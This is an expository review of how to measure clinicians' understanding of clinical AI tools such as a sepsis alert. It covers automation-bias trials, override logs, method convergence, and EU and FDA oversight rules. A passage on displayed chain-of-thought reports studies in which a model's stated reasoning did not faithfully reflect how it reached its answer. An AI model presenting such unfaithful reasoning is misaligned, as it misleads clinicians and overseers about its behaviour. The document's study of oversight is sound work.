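An earlier trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. Clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause of acute respiratory failure in nine written cases. They did two cases without AI as a baseline. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the trial included clinicians in 13 American states, of whom 226 saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

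Jabbour and colleagues found that predictions from a standard model, shown with explanations, raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the harm. Each clinician saw only six AI predictions and had little chance to learn where the biased model failed, so the result shows how clinicians respond to an unfamiliar tool. Clinicians who had used the same tool for years might do better.

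More recent trials have used language models. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, set out the protocol for a trial with physicians in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

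Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. This is an average over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those was about twice as large.

The training covered AI in general, and no knowledge of ChatGPT could have helped the physicians identify which recommendations the researchers had altered. The trial therefore measured how carefully they checked advice. Even that is hard to infer from an individual's answers. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so a physician who avoided a planted error may have recognised it or may never have opened the recommendation.

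A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warnings with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations again contained deliberate errors. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warnings could be a useful safeguard, but a physician could improve her reliance on ChatGPT by checking whenever the light is red, without changing her mental model of it.

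Clinicians may also have doubts that their decisions don't show. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered before and after seeing a language model's output. When the output was biased, their second answers were much more likely to stay the same or get worse, but they tended to rate the output lower. The estimates are very imprecise, and an unchanged answer doesn't necessarily indicate harm, since bad advice gives physicians no reason to improve their answers. Still, the ratings suggest that some physicians noticed a problem, which their answers alone would not have shown.

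### Why a doctor accepts wrong advice

Suppose the sepsis alert fires for a man on routine antibiotics after bowel surgery. He has no infection, but his doctor treats him for sepsis. She may have a false belief about the alert, but there are at least four other explanations.

| Possible reason | What happened | How a researcher could check |
|---|---|---|
| False belief about the tool | She doesn't know that antibiotic orders raise the score | Ask whether the alert would have fired without the order |
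| Haste | She knows this but didn't think of it | Give her a similar case with no time limit |
| Workload | She had doubts but too many other patients to examine him | Compare her decisions on busy and quiet shifts |
| Fear of liability | She expected blame if she ignored the alert and he turned out to have sepsis | Ask what she would do if nobody recorded the alert |
| Independent agreement | She already suspected sepsis because his heart was racing | Record her judgement before she sees the alert |

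Better training about the tool would help only with the first reason, or perhaps the second if it made the fact easier to remember. The reasons can also combine. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to AI output as it becomes harder to check. A doctor with a vague doubt might investigate it on a quiet afternoon but not at four in the morning.

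Written cases remove some of these pressures, and so remove some of the reasons for accepting bad advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language-model support have used written cases or structured tasks instead of live consultations. Haste and workload are less likely explanations when a doctor accepts wrong advice in a quiet room with plenty of time, though a doctor who rejects it there may still accept it on the ward.

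A few questions right after a decision can narrow the possibilities. The researcher might ask the clinician, "What did you think before you saw the alert?", "How likely is it that the alert was right about this patient?" and "What could have made it fire by mistake?" The last question is the most useful for studying her mental model, because the researcher can check her answer against how the tool works. Her account of why she followed the alert is weaker evidence, for the reasons Nisbett and Wilson gave.

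General ratings of an AI are a poor substitute for questions about a specific case. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians' ratings of the AI's reliability did not predict how often they gave the drug. But questions about a case can influence later decisions. A doctor who has just explained what might set off a false alarm will probably look for it in the next patient. The researcher can keep the questions until the end, though the doctor will then remember the cases less well, or ask them after randomly selected cases and check whether the doctor's behaviour changes.

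### Override logs

Hospital software can record when an alert fired, who saw it, whether they dismissed it and what they ordered next. These logs cover real patients and ordinary shifts, and collecting them takes none of the clinicians' time. But to calculate Clinician A's two override rates from a log, the researcher has to know which alerts were right. A later diagnosis of sepsis is an imperfect guide, because the alert may have influenced the doctor who recorded it.

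Suppose a surgical ward's log contains 200 sepsis alerts, half of them for patients on routine antibiotics. Doctors dismissed 90 of the 100 alerts for these patients and 60 of the other 100. They may have learned that antibiotic orders cause false alarms. Or they may have thought there was less left to do for patients already on antibiotics, a judgment that requires no knowledge of how the alert works.

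Dismissed alerts look the same in the record if nobody noted a reason. One doctor might have examined the patient and found no infection, another might have started treatment an hour earlier, and a third might have been clearing the screen to reach a drug chart. Requiring doctors to select a reason would help only if they answered honestly, and a doctor in a hurry may choose whichever option comes first. Asking doctors about a small random sample of dismissals, within an hour of each, would probably give better information than requiring a reason for every one.

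Apparent acceptance in the log is just as ambiguous. This alert often fires after a doctor has already suspected sepsis, so a doctor who orders blood cultures ten minutes later may have followed the alert or may have decided on the cultures before it appeared.

The most serious gap in alert logs is that they omit patients for whom no alert fired. If the tool missed a chemotherapy patient's sepsis, the log has no entry for him and can't show whether his doctor was falsely reassured. The researcher has to start from the records of every patient who had sepsis, find those without an alert, and compare how quickly doctors treated them with how quickly doctors treated similar patients before the hospital introduced the tool. A longer delay would suggest that doctors were relying on the alert to warn them, although staffing or the mix of patients may also have changed. To learn how a particular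 doctor interpreted the absence of an alert, someone would still have to ask her.

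## Whether different methods give the same answer

A nurse might do well on a prediction test about a sepsis alert but draw a poor concept map of it. One of the scores may be wrong, or the two tasks may draw on different parts of what she knows. Researchers can investigate this by testing the same people with several methods and checking whether those who score high on one also score high on the others, which is called convergence.

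### How high a correlation can go

Two sound measures of the same thing won't agree perfectly, because each contains some noise. Suppose a nurse's score is the sum of her true standing on whatever the test measures and a random error. The test's reliability is then the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between people. If the errors in two measures are unrelated,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

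Suppose a concept map has a reliability of 0.6 and a prediction test has a reliability of 0.7. Even if both measured the same understanding, so that their true correlation was 1, researchers could expect to observe a correlation of only √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.65.

Dividing an observed correlation by this ceiling gives an estimate of the true correlation. If the map and the test correlate at 0.30, the estimate is 0.30 / 0.65 = 0.46, so noise partly explains why the observed correlation is low, but the two still seem to measure partly different things. If their reliabilities were only 0.3 and 0.4, the ceiling would be 0.35 and the estimate 0.87, which would suggest that both measure nearly the same thing but do so poorly.

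The correction needs a reliability estimate that includes how much a nurse's own concept map would change from one week to the next. Agreement between scorers, which was almost perfect in the Stanford studies (0.96), doesn't measure that change. A researcher who used it would set the ceiling too high and mistake some of the noise for a real difference between methods. Small samples add uncertainty. If the true ceiling is 0.65, a study of 36 people could easily find a correlation anywhere between 0.41 and 0.81.

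### Several kinds of knowledge, several methods

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a design that helps separate noise from real differences. The researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods. For the sepsis alert, the traits could be knowledge of its inputs and knowledge of its weak spots, and the methods could be a concept map and a prediction test, which would give each nurse four scores. The invented correlations below show two ways the methods could disagree.

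| Scores compared | Mostly noise | Mostly different objects |
|---|---|---|
| Same knowledge, different methods | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Different knowledge, same method | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Different knowledge, different methods | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The first row is the same in both cases. In the noisy case, every correlation is low, but scores for the same knowledge still correlate most strongly. Longer tests and better scoring should make the methods agree more closely. In the other case, nurses' two map scores correlate at 0.60 even though they concern different knowledge. Something specific to the method, perhaps skill at drawing maps, must be affecting both. Scores that correlate this well can't be mostly random error, so longer tests would do little to make the maps agree with the predictions.

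Resick, Murase and colleagues (2010), in *Mental Model Metrics and Team Adaptability*, used this design with 56 teams of four students. Each team governed a simulated city, which an earthquake struck halfway through the session. The students later judged the same ten decisions, such as building power plants or cutting taxes, in three ways. They rated how closely each pair of decisions was related, and the researchers turned these ratings into Pathfinder networks. They also ranked the ten decisions by priority and rated the importance of each separately. For each method, the researchers calculated how similar teammates' answers were and how closely they matched three experts' answers.

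| Methods compared | Similarity between teammates | Closeness to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Networks and rankings | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| Networks and ratings | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Rankings and ratings | 0.02 | 0.37 |

These six correlations average 0.18. When both were measured with the same method, similarity and closeness to the experts correlated at 0.37 for networks, 0.63 for rankings and 0.62 for ratings, an average of 0.54. This pattern resembles the right-hand column of the invented example. Resick and colleagues suggest that the three methods may be measuring different things.

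The contrast is probably exaggerated, though. Both scores within a method came from the same answers, so one careless student would have lowered both. Teammates who all agree with the experts must also agree with one another. The questions also differed between methods, since a student can see two decisions as closely related without considering either important. The figure of 0.02 between rankings and ratings is more troubling, because both tasks were about importance.

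Only the networks predicted how well the teams did. Teams whose networks were closer to the experts' responded faster to the earthquake and ended with a larger population, even after the researchers allowed for gaming experience and earlier results. But the students completed the measures after two of the three rounds that followed the earthquake, so responding well may be part of why some teams' networks were closer to the experts'.

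### Comparisons within the same person

*Mental Model Assessments* (Evans, Jentsch and Hitt, 2001) compared three methods more directly. Using the same 20 terms about driving, 36 people each rated how related pairs of terms were, drew a concept map and sorted cards. The researchers randomly assigned people to the six possible task orders. The methods agreed very little. On average, one person's results from the three methods agreed less than different people's results from the same method.

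Noise alone does not easily explain this. If the three methods captured the same knowledge, a person's card sort should resemble her own map at least as much as it resembles a stranger's card sort. Noise would lower both kinds of agreement. The methods therefore seem to impose some structure of their own, which makes different people's card sorts more alike. The M-Tool study by van den Broek and colleagues did not compare people in this way.

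The order of the tasks also affected the results. A nurse who has just sorted the sepsis alert's inputs into piles may well reproduce those piles in her map, and the two would then agree because the first task influenced the second. Evans and colleagues varied the order across participants, which lets researchers detect such effects but doesn't remove them from any one person's results.

Other comparisons have found limited agreement. According to *Evaluating shared mental model measures*, Dorsey and colleagues (1999) scored relatedness ratings and concept maps against experts' answers and found positive correlations, but not high enough to suggest that the two measured the same thing. Banks and Millward (2007) found no significant correlation between relatedness ratings and a measure of the procedures that both members of a team reported. But participants chose their own concepts for the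 procedural measure, so the two tasks differed in content as well as method.

Different methods sometimes give similar answers. *Convergence Or Divergence Of Expert Mental Models* (Fiore, Fowlkes and Martin-Milham, 2000) studied how experts with different roles in training understood situation awareness, which means keeping track of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Different measures gave substantially similar pictures of how the concepts were related, while different groups of experts agreed less. People who teach a subject may have organised it so thoroughly that the same structure appears in whatever task they do. If so, methods might agree more for a clinician who trains others to use an alert than for one who first used it last month, but nobody seems to have tested this with clinical tools.

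### Comparisons with performance

Another way to compare methods is to test which ones predict how well people do a job. Rowe and Cooke (1995), in *Measuring mental models*, did this with four methods and a fault-finding task. As Politowicz and colleagues describe the study, the methods were thinking aloud, diagrams, relatedness ratings of 11 components, and a laddering interview, in which people listed the system's components and connections from memory. Three of the four predicted performance. The laddering interview and the relatedness ratings did so independently, meaning that each improved on predictions made from the other alone.

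If two measures each correlate at 0.4 with performance, each alone explains 16% of the variation in it. Together they explain 32% if they are uncorrelated, but only about 17% if they correlate at 0.9. So if each measure still predicts performance after controlling for the other, the two methods don't duplicate each other.

The interview and the ratings may have captured different parts of the mental model, since one required recall and the other only recognition. But two noisy measures of the same thing can also each add to a prediction, because combining them partly cancels out their errors. Either explanation supports using both methods, since together they predict better than one alone.

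Diagrams and prediction tasks can also give different results. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman et al., 2023) cites a study in which people with more adequate diagrams did not do better on a prediction task (St-Cyr and Burns, 2002). It also cites work on a simulated industrial process in which operators could perform well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of the process (Berry and Broadbent, 1988).

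The last finding matters for hospitals because experience can teach people what to do without teaching them why. A nurse may have learned, correctly, to examine certain surgical patients before acting on an alert, but believe that the alert misfires because their heart rates are high. If the real cause is antibiotics, she would not expect it to misfire when a medical patient with a normal heart rate starts taking them. Similarly, the weights clinicians say they give to cues can differ from the weights calculated from their decisions.

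### Evidence from team research

If methods measure different things, the choice of method can change a study's conclusions. The best evidence comes from research on shared mental models, meaning how similarly team members understand their work. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 23 studies of about 1,500 teams. It compared how strongly shared models were linked to how members worked together, such as their coordination and planning, and to how well the team performed. The correlations below include a correction for unreliability.

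| How researchers elicited the models | Link to working together | Link to performance |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Concept maps or card sorts | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Questionnaires | −0.05 | 0.39 |

The order of the methods reverses between the columns. A researcher who used questionnaires could conclude that shared models are unrelated to how teams work together, while one who used similarity ratings would find a modest link. For performance, questionnaires show the strongest link. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus suggest that how knowledge is organised matters for both outcomes, whereas its content matters only for performance.

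That explanation goes further than the data support. Each figure rests on between three and nine correlations, and the paper cautions against detailed comparisons between methods. The questionnaire results for working together varied so widely that the average of −0.05 describes few of the studies. Most teams also completed only one kind of measure, so some of the differences between methods may be differences between teams. In the simulated city, where the same teams used all three methods, importance ratings did not predict performance.

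Agreement within a team is also different from accuracy. If every nurse on a ward believes that the sepsis alert accounts for a weakened immune system when it doesn't, they share a mistaken model. Team members may also share less than they think. *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale* (van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes measures of how similar people's knowledge is from ratings of how similar they feel it to be. In earlier research it cites, actual similarity was associated with better performance, while perceived similarity was associated with a team's capacity to keep working together.

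### Using more than one method

Hoffman and colleagues write that there is enough evidence to conclude that different methods "can converge", but one of the two works they cite, the driving study by Evans and colleagues, found very low convergence. The claim is defensible if it means only that methods sometimes agree, since Fiore and colleagues found substantial agreement, but it gives no reason to expect agreement in a new study. The evidence much better supports Hoffman and colleagues' recommendation, later in the same article, to use more than one method because results from different tasks might not match.

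Combining methods is most useful when the researcher compares particular beliefs instead of total scores. Suppose a nurse doesn't mention antibiotics in an interview, but links them to the risk score when a mapping task gives her a box labelled "antibiotic order", and correctly predicts that removing the order would lower the score. Her interview and map would get different marks for this belief, but the results are compatible. Averaging the marks would hide that she can work out the connection when prompted but doesn't think of it otherwise.

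Elicitation takes time, so Hoffman and colleagues suggest that a representative group of 10 to 12 participants can be enough. That is probably enough to bring out the most common beliefs on a ward, but it can miss rarer ones. If one nurse in ten holds a dangerous false belief, there is a 28% chance that a random group of 12 will include nobody who holds it. The group is also too small to show how common a belief is. If six of the 12 hold it, the exact 95% confidence interval for the staff as a whole runs from 21% to 79%.

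Hoffman and colleagues suggest that if the quality of people's mental models aligns with their performance, later studies might measure performance alone. A study of 12 people is too small to establish this, since an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.83. Noise also makes a real relationship harder to detect. If the true correlation between understanding and performance were 0.7, and noise would reduce even a perfect correlation to 0.65, researchers could expect to observe about 0.45. Only about three in ten studies of 12 people would then produce a statistically significant result.

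A larger study could show that understanding and performance are related, but performance might still be a poor substitute for asking clinicians what they understand. If the two correlate at 0.5 and both follow a normal distribution, a third of the clinicians who perform above average will have below-average understanding. The relationship may also hold only for the cases in the study. And if the manufacturer updates the tool, old performance figures can't show who would notice the change. Using performance as a substitute makes more sense for a developer who wants to know which of two displays leads to better decisions on average and doesn't need to know what any one clinician believes.

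No single method has emerged as the best. Langan-Fox, Code and Langfield-Smith reviewed the options in *Team mental models* (2000) and recommended choosing a method based on the problem under investigation, the practical demands on participants and the theory behind the method. For a clinical tool, choosing by the problem means deciding which beliefs matter. The table below compares what each method can reveal about the concepts a clinician connects with the tool, what she thinks causes what, the conditions under which her beliefs apply, where she expects the tool to fail, and whether she uses what she knows under pressure.

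| Method | Concepts | Causes | Conditions | Failures | Use under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Those she thinks to mention | Yes | If the researcher asks | If the researcher asks | No |
| Recall of a real case | Those that came up in the case | Yes | If the researcher changes the facts | Mainly false alarms | Partly, from memory |
| Thinking aloud | Those she attends to | Sometimes | If the cases bring them out | If the cases bring them out | Only in a realistic simulation |
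| Rating her own understanding | No | No | No | No | No |
| Card sort or similarity ratings | How she relates the supplied ones | No | Only with a separate card for each | Only with cards about failures | No |
| Repertory grid | Yes, in her own terms | No | Through differences between patients | If the patients include some | No |
| Concept map or causal diagram | Yes, most clearly on a blank sheet | Yes | If she writes them in | If she writes them in | No |
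| Prediction test | Only by inference | Partly, by changing one fact | Yes, with enough cases of each kind | Yes, if the cases include them | No |
| Error-finding test | Those in the planted errors | Those in the planted errors | Those in the planted errors | Only if she needs to know them to spot an error | No |
| Reliance experiment | No | No | If the tool's errors share a pattern | If the tool's errors share a pattern | Only in a realistic simulation |
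| Records of use | No | No | Weakly | Weakly, and only when an alert fired | Yes, but without her reasons |

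## Judging whether a clinical AI is understood well enough to be overseen

To judge whether its staff understand a sepsis alert well enough to oversee it, a hospital needs to know what they believe about it and have a standard to compare those beliefs against. The law is an obvious place to look for that standard, especially in the European Union, where the rules on high-risk AI explicitly mention understanding.

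### What European law requires

Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices that contain AI. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text current to 27 July 2026, requires suppliers to provide these systems in a form that lets people oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

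The original proposal set a higher standard by requiring overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations, as quoted in *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021). The adopted wording is more realistic, but someone now has to decide which limitations are relevant. The sepsis alert's missed cases among chemotherapy patients are clearly a relevant limitation.

Article 14 requires only that overseers be "enabled" to understand the system. A supplier could arguably satisfy it with clear instructions and a good display, even if no nurse on the ward ever read them. Under the Act's Article 26, hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals,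 organisations often offer an organisational chart as evidence of competent oversight. Such a chart identifies who is responsible for the alert but doesn't show how well they understand it.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by product safety law, including medical devices. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission can also relax some requirements where a product's own safety law gives equivalent protection. A private hospital's existing sepsis alert could therefore remain exempt for years.

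The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to make sure staff understand AI. Organisations must now support staff AI literacy but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". This change does not remove Article 26's separate requirement for competent overseers.

None of these provisions contains a test of understanding or a pass mark. The Commission's guidelines on Articles 14 and 26 or the overdue technical standards could supply a method. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats a proper understanding of the system as one component of effective oversight. It notes that several other countries, including Argentina and South Africa, already have rules on human involvement in decisions made with AI, though these are less detailed.

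### The American rule on independent review

In American law, the issue arises in deciding whether software is a medical device. Under a 2016 statute, software that advises health professionals is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support the professional's decision. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

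The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The latest version, issued on 29 January, replaced one from three weeks earlier and is not legally binding. For the condition on independent review, the law firm Frier Levitt reports that the FDA recommends the software or its labelling should state the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The National Law Review notes that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is, since a doctor in a hurry has less chance to review its output.

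All this concerns what the maker intends and what the software displays. No one has to find out whether any doctor has understood it.

The sepsis alert would probably fail the conditions anyway. The blog DocNotes (2026) interprets the guidance as keeping software that detects sepsis from real-time data under regulation. This fits one of the FDA's examples, in which a tool that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems may escape enforcement, but one that predicts an event within 24 hours remains a device. The ordinary rules for devices, rather than the condition about independent review, would then govern the use of the sepsis alert.

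Reviewing the basis of a recommendation is also different from understanding the tool. If the alert fires and lists a heart rate of 120 and a lactate of 4, a doctor can check both figures. If it does not fire for a chemotherapy patient with sepsis, the doctor has no recommendation to review.

### Which account of the tool is correct?

A hospital that writes its own test needs an answer key, and a reference model for a clinical AI can be hard to establish.

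Many tools come with explanations that a separate method produces after the model has calculated its output. A bar chart beside the sepsis score might show temperature as the largest contributor. If the researcher marks answers against the chart, a nurse who repeats it gets full marks, even if changing the temperature barely moves the score. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Marzyeh Ghassemi and others that common explanation methods may not make individual decisions transparent and should not replace rigorous validation. It is safer to mark answers against how the score responds when the researcher changes an input. However, lowering the lactate of a very sick patient while leaving everything else unchanged may produce a record that no real patient could have, and the model's response to it is weak evidence of how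 it responds to real patients.

If the supplier refuses to let the hospital run test cases, the researcher can only estimate the alert's behavior from past records. Suppose the hospital finds 30 immunosuppressed patients who had sepsis without a fever, and the alert missed 18 of them. The miss rate is 60%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 41% to 77%. The records support the claim that the alert often misses such patients, but not that it misses most of them, so the researcher should not mark a nurse wrong for saying "about half".

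If a company takes over a system and turns it into a high-risk one, the Omnibus entitles the company to information about the system's "known limitations and failure modes". A hospital could ask for the same information in its purchase contract.

An update can make a clinician's correct belief about the tool false. If the supplier removes antibiotic orders from the sepsis alert's inputs, a surgical nurse who knew the alert used them now has an outdated mental model. The hospital can also change the tool's behaviour without changing the software, for instance by measuring lactate less often. Evaluators should therefore record the tool's version and the date with every test result.

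Even one version of a language model may have no single right answer. *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews which found that these models' answers depend on the wording of the question and the order of the information, and are not always reproducible. A researcher can enter the same case many times and use how often the model gives each answer as the reference model.

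Suppose a language model recommends antibiotics in 14 of 20 runs. A doctor who knew its habits perfectly could do no better than predict antibiotics every time, and she would be right in about 70% of runs. A score of 70% on such cases might therefore reflect a perfect understanding. Asking for probabilities makes this easier to see. If the model gives an answer with probability *p*, the lowest average Brier score anyone can achieve is

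*p*(1 − *p*)

The lowest possible average score here is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, which a doctor gets by answering "70%". A doctor who is certain that the model will recommend antibiotics averages 0.30. The researcher should compare each doctor's score with 0.21 instead of zero, and remember that 20 runs give only a rough estimate of *p* (the exact 95% confidence interval is 46% to 88%).

The clinician's prompts are also part of the system. Rahdari and colleagues had 12 clinicians think aloud while they worked through complex written cases with a language model. Seven used it as they liked, and they tended to type simple requests, scan the answer for a detail that confirmed their view, and move on. The other five first wrote a note to a specialist, then used it as the prompt, and they engaged more deeply with the answers. The groups were small and the sessions differed in other ways, so the note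 may not explain the whole difference. But testing a model only with a researcher's carefully written prompts would provide little evidence about the answers clinicians get with their own.

Sanchez, Yun and colleagues point out that some AI systems now act on a user's behalf across files and applications. Their example is a programmer who wrongly believes a coding agent cannot read certain files, and so sends confidential data to another company. For a clinical tool of this kind, the reference model would have to cover what the tool can read and change as well as what it recommends.

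### When the tool displays its reasoning

Many language models generate a chain of thought, intermediate steps written in words, before they give a final answer. These steps often make the answer more accurate. Users may see them in full, as a summary written by a smaller model, or only as labels such as "analysing". Lack and colleagues argue that clinicians may assume this text records how the model reached its answer. They cite studies in which the displayed steps did not faithfully represent that process.

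On their account, the text makes the model seem to think, but this alone does not lead people to defer to it. They defer when they also believe that the model knows more than they do. In a study that Lack and colleagues describe, some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

They also warn of false generalisation. A doctor who sees a model detect pneumonia well on chest scans may assume that it is good at diagnosis in general, including rare diseases that nobody has tested it on. Her mental model then has the error boundary in the wrong place. A display that reads like a colleague's reasoning may encourage this mistake, because a colleague who reasons well about pneumonia usually reasons well about other chest diseases.

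The paper offers arguments but no new data, and it calls some of the evidence for this deference anecdotal. It also reviews a study of skin diagnosis in which explanations made lay people more prone to automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. So the danger probably depends on the user and the task.

The explanation a model displays can mislead researchers who are trying to elicit a doctor's understanding of it. Suppose a language model recommends antibiotics and gives the patient's high lactate as the reason. A doctor repeats this reason in an interview, and the researcher, reading the same text, marks it correct. To check the reason, the researcher could delete the lactate value and run the case another 20 times. If the model recommends antibiotics about as often as before, the lactate was not necessary for the recommendation. This shows that the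 doctor cannot use the stated reason to predict what the model will do for a patient with a normal lactate, although the reason could still be true, since the other findings might have been enough on their own.

Lack and colleagues conclude that people should not ask models to give users reasons for their outputs. This seems too strong, because a doctor can check the stated reasons against the facts, whatever process produced them. If they mention a penicillin allergy that the patient doesn't have, she can catch the mistake. She can also check a guideline that the model cites, which is close to what the American rule means by reviewing the basis of a recommendation. The text is useful as a list of claims about the patient, but it is much less reliable as an account of how the tool works.

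### Do overseers need to understand the tool?

Some ethicists doubt that clinicians need to know how a tool reaches its answers. Lack and colleagues describe an argument that the philosopher Alex John London made in 2019. Doctors often prescribe a drug without knowing exactly how it works, and they are justified because good clinical studies have shown that it has a particular effect in a specified group of patients. By the same reasoning, evidence that an AI tool improves patients' outcomes justifies using it, and an explanation of how the tool works is neither necessary nor a substitute for that evidence.

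Others set more demanding standards. Lack and colleagues mention a view that a patient can give informed consent only if she knows the steps by which the AI reached its output. Few clinicians could meet that standard for a learned model. A more moderate view, close to the wording of Article 14, is that overseers must at least know the tool's limitations, because they can't watch for failures they don't expect.

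The moderate position is closer to London's than it seems. A drug study justifies treatment only for specified patients in specified circumstances, and a doctor who prescribes the drug has to know who should not take it. Similarly, a doctor who uses a sepsis alert has to know that it has not proved reliable for immunosuppressed patients without a fever. This functional understanding requires no knowledge of the model's inner workings. Lack and colleagues, who accept London's argument, write that users should understand that the output can be wrong and should ideally know in which kinds of cases errors are more likely. They regard this as a matter of measuring the tool's performance, not explaining its outputs.

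Unlike a drug, which acts on the body whatever the doctor believes about it, an alert helps a patient only through what the staff do next. A trial of the alert therefore measures the combined effect of the tool and the people who used it. If the nurses in the trial had learned about the patients the alert misses, the benefit may be smaller at a hospital where the nurses have not.

An average benefit can also hide harm to a few. Imagine 1,000 patients with sepsis, 50 of whom are immunosuppressed and have no fever. The alert lowers the death rate among the other 950 from 20% to 18%, which saves 19 lives. For the 50, staff are reassured when the alert does not fire, and the death rate rises from 30% to 40%, which means five more deaths. The hospital saves 14 lives overall and is right to use the alert, but it could also prevent those five deaths if staff knew when not to be reassured by the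 lack of an alert.

People still disagree about who needs this knowledge. A hospital could have the software show "not reliable for this patient" beside the name of everyone on chemotherapy, so that nurses don't need to remember the weakness. This is often the better solution, and Article 14 allows for measures that the supplier builds in. But the warning protects only against known failures, and only if the record shows which patients have a weak immune system. Someone also needs enough structural knowledge to foresee new failures, for instance when surgeons change which patients get preventive antibiotics. One person in the hospital may be enough for that, but everyone who treats patients at night needs to know which patients the alert misses.

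### An evaluation of the sepsis alert

A hospital that wants to judge how well its staff understand a tool should identify the tool's failures before choosing questions or methods. The researchers run the alert on past records, look for patients it got wrong, and ask clinicians how each kind of error could hurt someone. They find immunosuppressed patients the alert missed and false alarms it raised after surgery.

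The researchers next interview about a dozen people from different professions and shifts, including temporary staff, to find misconceptions. One nurse says the alert takes cancer treatment into account, because the diagnosis appears on the same screen. Another says it "waits for the lactate". The researchers had not thought of this, so they run the model with the lactate missing and find that it treats the value as normal. A patient in early sepsis can therefore have a low score because his lactate result has not come back. The researchers have now found a false belief and corrected their reference model, and the list has three failures.

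The prediction test gives each failure ten cases, plus five comparison cases that look similar but turn out differently.

| Failure | Ten test cases | Five comparison cases |
|---|---|---|
| Missed patients | Weak immune system, sepsis, no fever: silent | Weak immune system, sepsis, fever and high lactate: fires |
| False alarms | Routine antibiotics after surgery, no infection: fires | Same findings, no antibiotics: silent |
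| Late alerts | Early sepsis, lactate pending, no antibiotic order: silent | Early sepsis, high lactate already back: fires |

Without the comparison cases, a doctor could score perfectly on the patients the alert missed by assuming that it never works for anyone on chemotherapy. The researchers score each failure separately and record each participant's own diagnosis before each prediction.

The final stage is a simulated shift. Each nurse looks after several patients, played by actors or represented by records, while the telephone rings and relatives ask questions. One patient is on chemotherapy and is slowly developing sepsis, and the alert stays silent, as the real one would. The researchers also plant a malfunction by stopping the scores from updating at two in the morning. Knowing the alert's usual weaknesses won't help a nurse find this fault, but a nurse who knows that it recalculates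 every hour may notice that nothing has changed since two. Under Article 14, overseers should be able to detect such anomalies, and a prediction test on single cases can't show whether they do.

Comparing the test with the simulation shows where the problem lies. The results for 40 nurses might look like this.

| | Examined the chemotherapy patient in time | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Knew from the test that the alert misses such patients | 18 | 12 |
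| Did not know | 3 | 7 |

Ten nurses did not know about the weakness, and training might help them. Three of the ten examined the patient anyway, probably because he looked ill. But 12 of the 19 nurses who failed to examine him in time already knew about it, so teaching them again would probably achieve little. They may need a reminder on the screen or fewer patients.

When the supplier updates the alert, the researchers run all 45 cases through the new version before anyone uses it. If it no longer uses antibiotic orders, the ten false alarms disappear. The staff who understood the old version best are then most likely to make a mistake, because they have learned to discount alerts after surgery, and those alerts have become more trustworthy. The hospital should tell them about the change before it happens and retest them on the cases whose answers changed.

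If no answers change, the staff's results probably still hold for these three failures, but the update may have introduced a fourth. The researchers can look for it by running both versions on the past year's records and examining the patients for whom the outputs differ.

### Pass marks and real shifts

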